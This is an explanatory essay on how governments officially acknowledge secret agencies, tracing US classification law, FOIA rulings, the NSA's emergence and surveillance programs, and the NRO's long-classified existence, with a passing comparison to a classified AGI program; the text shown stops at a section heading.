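# Official acknowledgment that secret agencies exist: the NSA, the NRO, CIA "neither confirm nor deny" responses, and classified AGI programs

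## What does it mean for a government to acknowledge that a secret agency exists?

Democratic governments have sometimes run agencies for years while declining to acknowledge that the agencies existed. President Harry Truman created the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, in a secret memorandum of October 24, 1952. The name of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates American spy satellites, was classified until the Defense Department announced the agency's existence in 1992. Since the 1970s, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has answered some requests for records by refusing to confirm or deny that it has them. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, the ship at issue in an early case.

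Official acknowledgment is a deliberate public statement that an agency, program or activity exists, made by an official entitled to make it. Citizens will struggle to question a government body, sue it or vote out the people who fund it while officials refuse to acknowledge that it exists. The same difficulty would arise with a classified program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at least as good as human experts at essentially all cognitive work.

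### Classification and the "fact of"

Classification is the system by which a government marks information as secret. The US armed forces have had secrecy orders since 1869, and presidents have set the rules since 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an authorized official may classify information only if they can reasonably expect its unauthorized disclosure to damage national security and can identify or describe the damage. The level is Confidential for expected damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or spare an agency embarrassment.

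Officials classify individual pieces of information, so two facts about one program can have different classification levels. Judges saw this in the Fourth Circuit's *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby* (1975), a dispute over a book by two former officials, where some government papers classified certain facts about a program as Top Secret and other facts about the same program as only Secret. Officials can also classify the fact that something exists separately from its details. In US usage this is called the "fact of" an activity, such as the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance, as distinct from the sharpness of the photographs. The Obama administration's order allows for this by letting an agency refuse to confirm or deny that it holds records whenever "the fact of their existence or nonexistence is itself classified".

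Officials usually argue that confirming even the bare existence of something can do harm because it reveals interest and ability. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, the Committee to Protect Journalists asked four US intelligence agencies for records bearing on their duty to warn him. The agencies argued that confirming they had such records would show that they could learn of such a plot in advance, while denying it would reveal a gap in their intelligence. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit accepted this argument in *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2021).

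The same kind of argument can be made about a whole agency, since a government that admits to having an office for satellite photography also admits to satellite photography. But the argument is weaker for broader secrets. An adversary can learn something about a man from the existence of a file on him, but very little about any one target from the existence of an agency with thousands of them. The agencies' success in court also doesn't prove much about how much harm acknowledgment would do, because judges in these cases ask only whether the official explanation is logical or plausible.

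### What counts as acknowledgment

A leak or a press report, however accurate, does not count as official acknowledgment. Under the executive order, unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify anything, so a document can be widely published and remain Top Secret. The Fourth Circuit reasoned that readers discount a journalist's claims from unnamed sources in a way they would not discount those of an official "in a position to know of what he spoke".

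Memoirs are harder to classify, because a former insider is credible enough for the government to censor but has no authority to acknowledge anything. The book in the Fourth Circuit case was by Victor Marchetti, formerly of the CIA, and John Marks, formerly of the State Department. The CIA first demanded 339 deletions and eventually insisted on 168. Marchetti and Marks replied that magazines had already printed some of the material, but when lawyers asked Marks whether he was the source for five such articles, he declined to answer each time. The court held that the earlier articles did not count as a release of the information. It also thought that readers would be more likely to believe the claims if these two men repeated them than if strangers did.

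Courts still apply different rules to what former CIA contractors and employees say, and although there are reasons for each rule, both favor secrecy. In the Supreme Court's *United States v. Husayn* (2022), the Guantánamo detainee known as Abu Zubaydah, who says that the CIA held him at a site in Poland, wanted evidence from two former CIA contractors. A lower court had thought that private individuals could not confirm or deny anything on behalf of the United States. The court-news site SCOTUSblog reported that the justices disagreed and blocked the request. But when someone seeking records relies on what former CIA employees have disclosed, the D.C. Circuit refuses to treat the disclosure as official.

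The Polish site is also an example of an open secret, something widely reported that the government still declines to confirm, which outsiders tend to find absurd. Courts have reasoned that official acknowledgment of a much-discussed fact "might well be new information", in a 1983 passage that the D.C. Circuit repeated in *Paul Hoch v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1990). Acknowledgment removes doubt, and a foreign government that can live with rumors of its cooperation may have to react to an admission.

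Open secrets can also serve worse purposes, though. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) gives the example of Stalin's Soviet Union, where everyone knew that certain acts led to a labor camp. The Party wanted people to know this because it frightened them, but it never published the list of offenses, since doing so would have invited scrutiny and foreign criticism.

American courts have decided who can officially acknowledge a secret mostly in suits under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. An agency that has officially acknowledged a fact can no longer withhold it. The requester has to point to an earlier disclosure that was official and documented, that matches the information now sought, and that was at least as specific. The D.C. Circuit accepts disclosures from the agency itself, its parent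 department, or the President. Statements by Congress, the press, former employees, foreign governments or unrelated agencies do not bind the agency. In the Khashoggi case, a State Department spokesman had told reporters that the United States had no advance knowledge of the disappearance, and the court held that his statement did not bind any of the four intelligence agencies.

Whether a statement counts as official acknowledgment depends far more on who makes it than on where they make it. In the D.C. Circuit's *Wolf v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2007), a researcher wanted CIA records on Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, a Colombian politician whose assassination in 1948 set off riots in Bogotá. The CIA would not say whether it had any. But in 1948 its director had testified to Congress about the riots, and the court held that his testimony had acknowledged that some records existed.

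A speaker's high rank does not by itself make a statement an official acknowledgment either. In 2017 President Donald Trump complained on Twitter about a newspaper's account of "my ending massive, dangerous, and wasteful payments to Syrian rebels". The D.C. Circuit found in *Jason Leopold v. CIA* (2021) that the tweet had not acknowledged any CIA records, because it could be read in several ways and never mentioned the CIA. The Second Circuit may be less strict. It lets judges weigh any relevant evidence that records exist, according to the petition in the ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2024).

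Governments also acknowledge secrets because doing so serves their interests. American officials once revealed that the country was developing missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The Fourth Circuit attributed the disclosure to a high-level decision to counter popular and congressional pressure for more missiles, and treated it as a valid declassification.

### Admitting an agency by steps

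A government can acknowledge many facts about an agency or keep them secret. The main ones are its existence, name, parent department, mission, head, legal basis, size, cost, and activities.

Suppose a country's defense ministry has long run a secret service that taps undersea cables. The prime minister tells parliament that a maritime intelligence agency exists but will not name it. A year later, the government identifies it as the Harbor Survey Office, part of the defense ministry, but declines to say what it surveys. The government later says the office collects foreign communications at sea, but keeps its director anonymous. The ministry then publishes her name, but not the law or decree under which she acts. When the decree is published, it doesn't give the office's size or budget. Eventually the ministry discloses that the office has 2,000 staff and a budget of $900 million. The public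 still doesn't know which cables the office taps or whose calls it keeps.

The order isn't fixed, and a government could publish a decree before it names a director. American law makes this piecemeal approach possible because courts insist on an exact match. Under *Wolf*, disclosing similar information does not oblige an agency to release the specific information someone wants, so an agency that concedes its name has conceded only that. Officials still worry that each admission makes the next secret easier to guess, and courts have taken the worry seriously, comparing scraps of intelligence to pieces of a jigsaw puzzle. That gives a government a reason to resist even the first admission, when the fact looks harmless.

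The word "acknowledged" describes an agency poorly unless the reader knows which facts officials have conceded. The prime minister's opening statement and the ministry's budget release are both official acknowledgments, but they leave parliament in very different positions.

### Deep and shallow secrets

How much a government's refusal to acknowledge an agency harms the public depends on what the public already suspects. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, in *Legal Secrets* (1988), distinguished shallow secrets from deep ones, and most later writers use her distinction. A secret is shallow if the person kept in ignorance knows or suspects that someone is withholding something, and deep if she has no idea that there is anything to find out. In Pozen's illustration, an employee may know that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance without knowing what anyone said there. This secret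 is shallow, and she can decide whether to press for more. If she has no idea that the meeting took place, the secret is deep, and being vigilant won't help her. Scheppele concluded that deep secrets are presumptively unjust, and that the law should require their disclosure unless there is a compelling reason against it.

Scheppele was writing about private disputes, such as those over contracts. Pozen applies the idea to governments and finds that it needs adjusting, because a government consists of many officials with different jobs and loyalties. One committee may know a program well while a few reporters half-suspect it and no one else would imagine it exists. He therefore treats depth as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know of the secret, who they are, how much they know and when they learn it.

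Pozen's main example is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know, the secret is very deep. Each additional person makes a leak or a lucky guess more likely. It also matters who knows, because a handful of Justice Department lawyers, whose job is to enforce the law, may object where a larger number of intelligence officers would not. A president who threatens to remove the prime minister "by any means necessary" makes the secret shallower without revealing the plot, because people then know roughly where to look. If the public learns of the plot the day after the killing, Pozen would still call it a deep secret, because by then no one can influence the decision.

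On this scale, a program that the executive has disclosed to Congress and the courts but not to the public lies somewhere in the middle. Unacknowledged special access programs, whose existence is classified, are near the deep end. Open secrets, which lack only official confirmation, are at the shallow end.

How deep a secret is depends on how specifically it is described, which Pozen calls the problem of specification. During the Second World War, every American could assume that the government was developing new weapons, but hardly anyone could have guessed that one of them was an atomic bomb. Whether the bomb program counts as a deep secret depends on which of those facts one has in mind. Similarly, most people assume that a great power spies, so an official who admits that "intelligence activities" take place tells them nothing new. Acknowledgment makes a secret shallower only if it is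 specific enough to tell people something they could not already assume.

Shallow secrets can also be harmful. Jenny-Brooke Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall University, has drawn attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal or possibly illegal government conduct. Pozen accepts that some deep secrets may be benign and some shallow ones highly objectionable, but he argues that deep secrecy is generally harder to justify, mainly because of its effect on accountability.

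### The three parts of accountability

Public accountability is the ability of people outside an institution to demand an account of its conduct, judge it and impose consequences. Outsiders need to know what the institution did and why. Some of them, whether voters, legislators or judges, must be able to judge that conduct against a standard such as the law. Their judgment must also be able to lead to consequences, for example a smaller budget, a court order or a new director.

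Acknowledging only that an agency exists gives legislators a little information, but no means to judge its conduct or impose consequences. If a prime minister acknowledged a secret cable-tapping service for the first time, a member of parliament could ask who runs it. She could not yet judge whether the taps were lawful or vote to cut a budget she had never seen.

Acknowledging that an agency exists reveals little, but further disclosure may depend on it. Under the Obama administration's order, people outside government can ask an agency to review a classified document for release, but they must describe the document well enough for the agency to find it with reasonable effort. Someone who has never heard of the agency cannot write that request. In a 1996 book that Pozen discusses, the political scientists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson make the general point that citizens must know a secret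 exists before they can even challenge the people who keep it, and are at those people's mercy until then.

Some checks on an agency, though, work without any public knowledge. The same executive order encourages officials who hold classified information to challenge its classification if they think it improper, and it lets the director of the government's Information Security Oversight Office require an agency to declassify information that it has classified in violation of the order. Insiders run these checks, which may restrain an agency, but people disagree about whether they can replace public accountability. Voters can also punish a government over an agency that it has never admitted to running, if reporters have found the agency and people believe the reports, but they will have a harder time getting a minister to answer questions about it.

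## How did the NSA become publicly known, and what did that reveal?

The NSA grew out of the Armed Forces Security Agency, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff set up in 1949 to pool the codebreaking of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The services kept their own listening stations and clashed with the new agency. During the Korean War, it produced worse strategic intelligence than American codebreakers had supplied in the Second World War. Truman ordered an inquiry in December 1951. George Howe, a former NSA historian, writes in *The Early History of NSA* that in June 1952 the investigators recommended giving the agency clearer powers and having it answer to the Secretary of Defense instead of the Joint Chiefs.

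Truman adopted most of this advice in his Top Secret memorandum of October 24, 1952, to the Secretaries of State and Defense. The full text is attached to the National Security Council's *ICRC Classification Review of 1952 Truman Memorandum on Communications Intelligence Activities* (1975). Truman declared the interception of foreign communications a national responsibility and put all the country's resources for it under the director of a "National Security Agency". The director had to be a military officer of at least three-star rank.

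The agency started work under its new name on November 4. The Department of Defense's *Interim Implementation of NSCID No. 9 Revised* (1952), an order from Defense Secretary Robert Lovett, renamed the Armed Forces Security Agency and transferred its staff, money and equipment to the NSA. The order was also Top Secret, and Lovett sent numbered copies to the heads of the three services, the Joint Chiefs and the NSA's director.

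Other officials had to know about the NSA because Truman had given the State Department, the FBI and the CIA seats on the board that oversaw communications intelligence. By 1955, more than 31,000 federal employees and contractors had clearance for this work, according to Thomas Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (1995), an internal NSA history. James Bamford's *The Puzzle Palace* (1982), partly reposted on the site Hack Liberty, claims that only a handful of people in government could know that the agency existed, but this can't be literally true, since the book also gives the agency ten thousand employees. Still, even senior officials could know little about what the agency did. Richard Russell, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, once asked, "What does the NSA do?"

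### From a spy case to a statute

The NSA first attracted wide press attention in 1954, when the government prosecuted one of its analysts, Joseph Petersen. He had worked with Dutch codebreakers during World War II and kept passing documents to Dutch intelligence afterwards. The NSA could have let him resign quietly, but its director, Ralph Canine, chose to prosecute, overriding the interagency board, which feared that publicity would badly damage the agency. Petersen pleaded guilty on the day his trial was due to begin, and a judge sentenced him to seven years in prison.

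The NSA got publicity anyway when the Associated Press described it as "essentially a radio monitoring service" with stations overseas, and noted that it was listed in neither the Washington directory nor the Pentagon phone book. The dispatch was not official acknowledgment, but reporters were writing about the agency only because the government had decided to take an NSA employee to court.

The government seems to have officially acknowledged the NSA in 1957, when the agency first appeared in the *US Government Organization Manual*. The year comes from a secondary source, Today in Civil Liberties History's *Secret Truman Order Creates National Security Agency*. Johnson quotes the manual's description without giving a date: the NSA "performs highly specialized technical and co-ordinating functions related to the national security." He calls this description a marvel of obfuscation. The manual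 named the agency but did not reveal that it intercepted messages or broke codes.

In 1959 Congress passed Public Law 86-36, the National Security Agency Act, which Johnson identifies as the first legislation to name the NSA. Its main purpose was administrative. Truman had created the agency by executive order, so no statute exempted it from the ordinary civil service rules, which were written for agencies that could publish their jobs and grades. The CIA had been exempt from the start. The Act gave the NSA its own personnel system, and section 6 protected the agency from having to disclose information about itself.

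A year later two of the agency's mathematicians, William Martin and Bernon Mitchell, publicly revealed far more than the manual had. They applied for leave in June 1960, flew to Mexico City and then Cuba, and reappeared in Moscow in September at a press conference broadcast on Soviet radio. They said that the NSA intercepted and broke the communications of American allies, naming Turkey, and they described its internal divisions and its arrangements with Britain and Canada. As former employees, they could not make an official acknowledgment, but anyone who followed the news could now form a fair idea of what the "highly specialized" functions were.

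The defections also brought the NSA its first big congressional investigation, by the House Un-American Activities Committee, which wanted to know how the agency had hired and cleared two future defectors. Over thirteen months, the committee held sixteen hearings and heard 34 current or former NSA employees testify in closed session. Its chairman called the NSA a "nest of sexual deviates", and a separate FBI screening of the staff led to the dismissal of some 26 people over their sexual conduct. The reforms that followed dealt with background checks, psychological assessment and employees who were late for work. The investigation showed that Congress could investigate an agency once everyone admitted that it existed, but it examined the NSA's staff and not its surveillance.

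### Was there ever "No Such Agency"?

There is little evidence that officials denied the NSA's existence, or even treated it as classified, though Washington insiders joked that the initials stood for "No Such Agency".

The best evidence that the NSA's existence was classified is that Truman's memorandum and Lovett's order, which both use the agency's name, were Top Secret. But a Top Secret document can contain facts that are not secret, and neither Truman nor Lovett wrote anything about whether the name could appear in public. Truman exempted communications intelligence from the government's general orders on classified material unless an authority represented on the oversight board applied them, so a rule about the name could have existed in the board's own regulations. Johnson discusses the agency's anonymity at some length and describes obscurity and omission, but mentions no order classifying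 its existence.

It is unclear whether the NSA's existence was formally classified between 1952 and 1957. It can't have been classified after that, because the government was printing the agency's name in a public manual. Even if the date of the manual entry is wrong, the government has openly named the NSA since the 1959 Act at the latest. The "No Such Agency" joke fits the National Reconnaissance Office much better.

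The agency's existence was never a very deep secret. Herbert Yardley, a former codebreaker, had described American codebreaking in a 1931 book, and congressional hearings on Pearl Harbor exposed more of it in 1945. In 1950 Congress made it a crime to disclose classified information about communications intelligence and so, as Johnson points out, implicitly acknowledged that such work was going on. An attentive citizen in 1953 could have guessed that some office was reading foreign messages, even without knowing its name.

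### Section 6 and the *Liberty* report

Under section 6 of the 1959 Act, no law requires the disclosure of the NSA's organization, functions or activities, or of the names, titles, salaries or number of its employees. Johnson calls the Act the "anonymity statute", but it also put the agency's name in the statute book, because Congress could hardly shield the agency by law without naming it.

Section 6 became more useful to the NSA after Congress passed FOIA in 1966. One FOIA exemption covers properly classified information, but the government has to defend the classification. Another covers information protected by a separate statute, such as Section 6, which applies whether or not disclosure would cause harm. The NSA can therefore use Section 6 to withhold facts about itself that would not qualify for classification. In the released copy of Johnson's history, for example, the reviewers cite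 Public Law 86-36 beside many of the deletions, including some in the acknowledgments, where Johnson thanks his colleagues.

Officials saw an advantage in relying on a statute. In August 1975, Morton Halperin, a former member of the National Security Council staff, was suing for release of the Truman memorandum, and a government review committee planned to reconsider its classification. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger asked the committee to wait, arguing that every earlier review had kept the memorandum Top Secret. In an internal note, a National Security Council official conceded that the committee might well decide the memorandum was not Top Secret, but called the exemption for information protected by statute "the first line of defense". The official did not name the statute, which may have been the 1959 Act, the 1950 ban on disclosing communications intelligence, or both.

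Section 6 played no part in a recent court victory by the NSA, though it might also seem the obvious basis for it. On June 8, 1967, Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American naval intelligence ship, killing 34 Americans. The staff of the House Appropriations Committee wrote a two-volume report on the communications failures involved in the incident, and the NSA obtained a copy in May 1968. Michelle Kinnucan, a researcher and veteran, requested the report under FOIA in 2019 and sued the following year.

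The Ninth Circuit ruled against Kinnucan on August 24, 2026. Judge Bress (2026), in *Kinnucan v. National Security Agency*, wrote that FOIA covers only "agency records", and that a document Congress writes and sends to an agency is not one if Congress clearly intended to keep control of it. The main evidence was a banner on both volumes of the report forbidding release without the committee's authorization. Kinnucan argued that the banner restricted only the committee's own decision to share the report, and that the restriction ended when the NSA got its copy. The judges disagreed, but they thought the case was closer than earlier ones in which Congress had given more detailed instructions.

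The court did not rely on any FOIA exemption, and Bress never mentioned section 6 or Public Law 86-36, so the ruling neither strengthens nor weakens the NSA's statutory protection against disclosure. It still leaves researchers with another obstacle, because a congressional committee can keep its own oversight report out of FOIA even after giving the agency a copy. The court advised Kinnucan to ask Congress for the report.

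### Surveillance by a named agency

Public knowledge of the NSA's name after 1957 was not enough to make the agency accountable. The best evidence comes from the Church Committee, the Senate committee under Frank Church of Idaho that investigated American intelligence in 1975 and 1976. It found that two large programs had collected Americans' messages for years while the agency's name was in print.

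The older program, SHAMROCK, predated the NSA. According to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, Army codebreakers approached the international telegraph companies in August 1945 and asked to keep their wartime access to foreign governments' telegrams. The companies' lawyers advised that this would be illegal in peacetime, but the companies agreed on condition that the Attorney General personally promise to protect them from lawsuits. In 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal told them that Truman and his Attorney General approved, and that the companies would not face criminal liability, at least while that administration was in office. Officials renewed the assurances in 1949, and the committee found no evidence that the companies ever sought them again.

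SHAMROCK lasted until May 1975. Three companies supplied copies of millions of telegrams sent to, from or through the United States. In the program's later years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 of them a month. The NSA said the original aim was to get the coded telegrams of certain foreign targets, and one of the companies, Western Union International, handed over little else. But RCA Global and ITT World Communications gave the NSA access to almost all the international telegrams they carried for Americans. The NSA never told the companies that it was reading Americans' messages and passing them on. The committee called SHAMROCK the largest government interception program affecting Americans, far bigger than the CIA's opening of mail.

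From the early 1960s until 1973, the NSA also searched international communications for the names of American citizens and groups on watch lists supplied by other agencies. The lists grew in 1967, when the Defense Department wanted to know whether foreigners were influencing the antiwar and civil rights movements. In July 1969 the NSA formalized the program as MINARET and extended it to Americans whose activities might cause civil disturbances. A separate list for drug trafficking, which included 450 Americans, produced about 1,900 reports for the narcotics bureau and the CIA. The NSA obtained no warrants for SHAMROCK or for the watch lists.

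By 1969 the government's handbook had listed the NSA for about twelve years, so the public could know that the agency existed. But its staff had instructions to keep its name off the MINARET surveillance reports and to limit knowledge of its role in the surveillance.

SHAMROCK ran for about eighteen years after the manual entry, and the watch lists began after it. This is strong evidence that naming an agency is not enough to prevent abuse. The NSA's later bulk collection of telephone records, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, also supports that conclusion. These cases are weaker evidence about whether naming helps at all, since nobody knows what the NSA would have done if officials had kept its name secret.

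The watch lists ended because of objections inside the government. In August 1973, Lew Allen, an Air Force general, became director of the NSA and suspended the distribution of MINARET reports. Around the same time, a senior Justice Department official discovered the program when a criminal prosecution led him to ask intelligence agencies about possible surveillance. He and the Attorney General concluded that the lists were of "questionable legality" and told Allen so in October. These internal checks worked without public knowledge, but they took about a decade and depended on a chance discovery and a new director's doubts.

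### The hearing of October 29, 1975

NSA director Lew Allen testified in public before the Church Committee on October 29, 1975. The committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976) records Church opening the session by saying that most Americans had never heard of the NSA and that its representatives had never before appeared at a public Senate hearing. Some later accounts go further than Church and call this the first public testimony to Congress by any head of the agency.

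The Ford administration tried to prevent the open hearing. A White House memorandum from two days before it, attached to Duval (1975), in *NSA Open Hearings*, complained that the committee was going ahead despite numerous requests and long negotiations. The committee's vice chairman, John Tower of Texas, also objected, arguing that public questioning put a fragile capability at risk and served no legislative purpose, because the committee had already investigated thoroughly in closed session. He also thought the NSA was the wrong target because it had carried out orders, and that the senators should have been asking who put names on the watch lists and why. By his count, the investigation had found only two major abuses in 23 years, and both had ended.

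Tower was right that the hearing did not stop either program. MINARET had ended two years earlier and SHAMROCK five months earlier, although SHAMROCK ended only months after the Senate created the committee. His point about who was responsible also had some merit, since other agencies had supplied most of the names. But voters could not judge those agencies, or the NSA, from closed sessions. Church said the committee would fail in its duty if it exempted the NSA from public accountability.

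He also explained that no statute established the NSA or defined the limits of its work, and that the executive directives that served as its charter did not specify what it could collect. The agency's general counsel told the committee that no existing statute controlled its signals intelligence, and claimed that the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, did not apply when the agency intercepted their international communications for foreign intelligence. The 1959 Act had protected the agency from disclosure but had not given Congress or the courts any rules for judging its conduct.

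The Church Committee split its public inquiry in two because its members disagreed about how much to reveal. Allen, the NSA's director, discussed the watch lists under oath and so officially acknowledged them. The committee took up SHAMROCK, the more contentious practice, after he testified. On November 6 one senator said he could not support the committee's decision to declassify information when the NSA's director had consistently said that disclosure would hamper the agency's work. The committee published its findings on SHAMROCK anyway. Under the rule that courts later applied in FOIA cases, a statement by Congress would not have required the NSA to confirm anything, but Americans learned from the findings that the government had been copying their telegrams for thirty years.

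## Why was the National Reconnaissance Office's existence secret until 1992?

The American effort to photograph the Soviet Union from space began partly in the open. In 1960 the CIA was running a secret satellite program, CORONA, disguised as a scientific project. The Air Force had its own program, SAMOS, which President Dwight Eisenhower had ordered to stay unclassified except for the details of its operations, its pictures and any work on sharper cameras. That August the Air Force set up an Office of Missile and Satellite Systems to manage SAMOS, and *Aviation Week* reported this as routine news. In *Out of the Black*, the intelligence historian Jeffrey Richelson (2008) reports that the Pentagon's unclassified telephone directory for April 1961 listed the office, with a subheading for satellite reconnaissance.

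Six days after John F. Kennedy's inauguration, the Pentagon's head of public affairs wrote to him about a "severe reduction" in what the press would learn about SAMOS. Richelson (2007), in *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976*, thinks this memo may be the earliest evidence of the new policy of secrecy. On September 6, 1961, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric wrote to the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, to confirm that their two agencies would combine their reconnaissance work in a National Reconnaissance Program. A new National Reconnaissance Office would manage it.

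According to a CIA memo of June 1963, the National Reconnaissance Office's title was classified Secret and the existence of its program Top Secret. The memo also gave ways to refer to the office's leaders and staff in unclassified papers without naming the office or the program. The director's public post as a senior Air Force civilian served as his cover. In March 1962 the Pentagon had also decided to classify details of every military space program as Secret or higher. Officials cited the proverb "at night all cats are grey", reasoning that hiding only the spy satellites would have drawn attention to them.

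### Fear of a Soviet response

On May 1, 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, which forced Eisenhower to stop flights over Soviet territory. He and Kennedy worried that the Soviets would target satellites next. Eisenhower was so cautious that he personally approved each use of an early satellite to intercept Soviet radar signals, even after it was in orbit.

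American officials were more worried about admitting to the reconnaissance satellites than about the Soviets learning of them. They didn't expect to hide them from the Soviet government, which was already protesting what it took to be espionage from space. But an American intelligence estimate of August 1960 concluded that acknowledging the program would compel the Soviets to react. As with other open secrets, a foreign government could ignore rumors more easily than an admission.

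Some insiders thought secrecy would make a Soviet reaction more likely. Richard Leghorn, whose company built the CORONA camera, argued in 1959 that secrecy made satellites look like espionage, which he considered the "worst possible" political context. According to Richelson (2007), in *Declassifying the “Fact of” Satellite Reconnaissance*, several of Kennedy's advisers made much the same argument to him, but he overruled them.

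Soviet protests faded after the Soviet Union began flying its own spy satellites, so the fading is weak evidence that Kennedy was right. By 1972 the two countries had signed an arms control agreement that each side would check by "national technical means", which most informed people took to mean satellites. The original reason for secrecy had lost most of its force about a decade after Kennedy imposed it, but the NRO stayed secret for another twenty years.

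### The Pentagon confirms the office, then stops

For its first ten years, the NRO was a fairly deep secret. Specialists and reporters knew that the United States flew spy satellites and could have guessed that some organization managed them, but the press did not mention the office until January 22, 1971, when the *New York Times* referred to it briefly in an article on intelligence and foreign policy. Officials ignored the reference, and no other newspaper pursued it. About half a dozen more mentions had appeared by the middle of 1973.

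On October 12, 1973, a special congressional committee studying government secrecy revealed the office's existence by printing its name in a report, unaware that the name was classified. The *Washington Post* followed with a long article on December 9, headlined "A $1.5 Billion Secret in Sky". The NRO prepared 33 pages of classified responses, which Richelson thinks were meant for members of Congress worried about the article's claims of cost overruns and evasion of oversight.

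Three days after the article, a cable authorized the Pentagon's press office to confirm, if a reporter asked, that the NRO existed and that a senior Air Force civilian ran it. An internal review attached to the NRO's *USIB Meeting on NRO Security Posture* (1974) quotes a spokesman's description, which did not mention satellites: "an office through which certain intelligence matters are administered".

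Officials could not agree on whether this was official acknowledgment, although it looks like it was, since the spokesman had authority to speak and chose his words deliberately. The 1974 reviewers thought that the congressional report had already acknowledged the office and that its name was now unclassified. The CIA took the same position that February, when it withdrew its objection to the name appearing in Victor Marchetti's book. Yet in the same month the NRO shelved a press release acknowledging its own existence. In September 1978 an NRO staff memo, *Declassification of "Fact Of" Photographic Satellite Reconnaissance*, reminded employees that the office was "still not officially admissible", so they could not tell even their families about it.

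In April 1980 Abraham Wagner, who ran a small research firm in California, sent the NRO a "Devil's Advocate" paper on ways of declassifying the office. He mentioned on the first page that the Pentagon's press office would confirm that the NRO existed. Donald Haas, the NRO's deputy director, apparently circled that sentence, and the press office later stopped confirming the office's existence. Richelson suggests that a paper meant to open up discussion may have led to greater secrecy. The circled sentence supports him, but he cites no surviving order that proves it.

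People still remembered the *Post* article after the retreat. The only effects were that reporters lost an official they could quote and former officials had to avoid the NRO's name in their writing. Stansfield Turner had headed the CIA and coordinated the other intelligence agencies as President Jimmy Carter's director of central intelligence. In a 1991 *Foreign Affairs* article, he called the NRO the "Satellite Reconnaissance Agency" and explained that its true name was classified "for reasons that are difficult to comprehend".

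### Carter admits the satellites in 1978

The government acknowledged its photographic satellites fourteen years before it acknowledged the office that ran them, mainly because of arms control. After President Richard Nixon signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements with the Soviet Union in May 1972, his administration had to persuade Congress that it could catch the Soviets cheating. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird proposed admitting to satellite reconnaissance so that officials could explain how they would check Soviet compliance without inspectors on the ground. He pointed out that the satellites were already widely known. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, rejected the proposal on the advice of two aides.

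William Colby, director of central intelligence from 1973, raised the matter again at a meeting of the interagency intelligence board on July 11, 1974. According to an attendee's account, the National Reconnaissance Office's *USIB Meeting on Release of "Fact Of"* (1974), Colby said that it made no sense in an open society to treat as secret something everyone knew, and that it was improper to go on "holding the fig leaf".

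Lew Allen, the NSA director who would testify before the Church Committee a year later, argued most effectively against Colby's proposal. Allen said that the current policy had never forced anyone to deny the satellites and that it spared contractors and procurement officers from unwanted discussion. He was most concerned about signals intelligence satellites, which intercept radio and radar transmissions. If officials admitted that satellites took photographs, people would ask whether they also intercepted signals, and a country that knows its signals are being intercepted can change how it communicates. Allen conceded that the policy looked silly, but he thought it clearly worked. The Treasury's representative arrived in favor of the proposal but changed his mind after hearing Allen.

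Admiral Vincent de Poix of the Defense Intelligence Agency disagreed with Allen. He thought that admitting to photographic satellites might act as a "lightning rod", drawing reporters and Congress away from the more sensitive parts of the NRO's work. Neither man had much evidence, since nobody had tried admitting to the satellites.

The 1974 reviewers also worried that an American admission would help efforts like Brazil's proposal for a United Nations treaty to regulate observation from space, or lead friendly countries to withdraw permission for bases. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's representative warned that the government could never take an admission back. James Plummer, the NRO's director, was willing to acknowledge the office's name, which had already appeared in the press many times, but not the satellites. Colby took his proposal to Kissinger in August, and Defense Secretary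 James Schlesinger opposed it the next day. The policy remained in place after that attempt and after further reviews in 1976 and 1977.

Carter faced Nixon's problem in 1978, while negotiating a second SALT treaty. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Paul Warnke, who now led the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, pressed him to acknowledge the satellites. In September, Turner's staff set out the arguments in the Office of Performance Evaluation and Improvement's *Meeting of the SPRC on Declassification of the "fact of" US Satellite* (1978). They thought acknowledgment might help officials defend the treaty, let them use some satellite pictures openly and make the government more credible. But they also called the secrecy of the bare fact the "first line of defense for security", and expected a series of further questions and FOIA requests once it ended. They doubted that an admission without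 photographs would persuade many people about SALT.

The trial of William Kampiles, a former CIA employee who had sold a reconnaissance satellite's manual to Soviet intelligence, added some urgency. It was due to start on October 30, and Turner's staff thought it might force the government to admit to the satellites anyway, in which case the government would get no credit for volunteering the fact. Turner favored acknowledging the satellites unobtrusively, by having officials start to mention them casually. He worried that a presidential announcement before the trial could hurt the prosecution, but the Justice Department disagreed.

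On September 20 a committee of the National Security Council recommended acknowledging that the United States operated photographic reconnaissance satellites. Carter approved the recommendation the next day and acknowledged the satellites in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center on October 1. Officials had prepared answers to 31 likely questions and allowed only one Pentagon office to give them.

The results partly supported both sides. Two weeks after the speech, the State Department found that the bad consequences some officials had feared had not occurred. But in November Turner's staff noted that, as they had predicted, the admission had not relieved public concern about SALT. Six weeks is too short a time to rule out harm, but the Soviet Union and the developing countries did not respond with the immediate outrage that opponents had imagined.

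Carter's statement did not cover the NRO or signals intelligence satellites. The president had publicly described satellite reconnaissance while the name of the agency responsible for it stayed secret. The government had disclosed the NSA in the opposite order, publishing the agency's name years before a director described any of its surveillance in public.

### The slippery slope and the case for keeping auditors out

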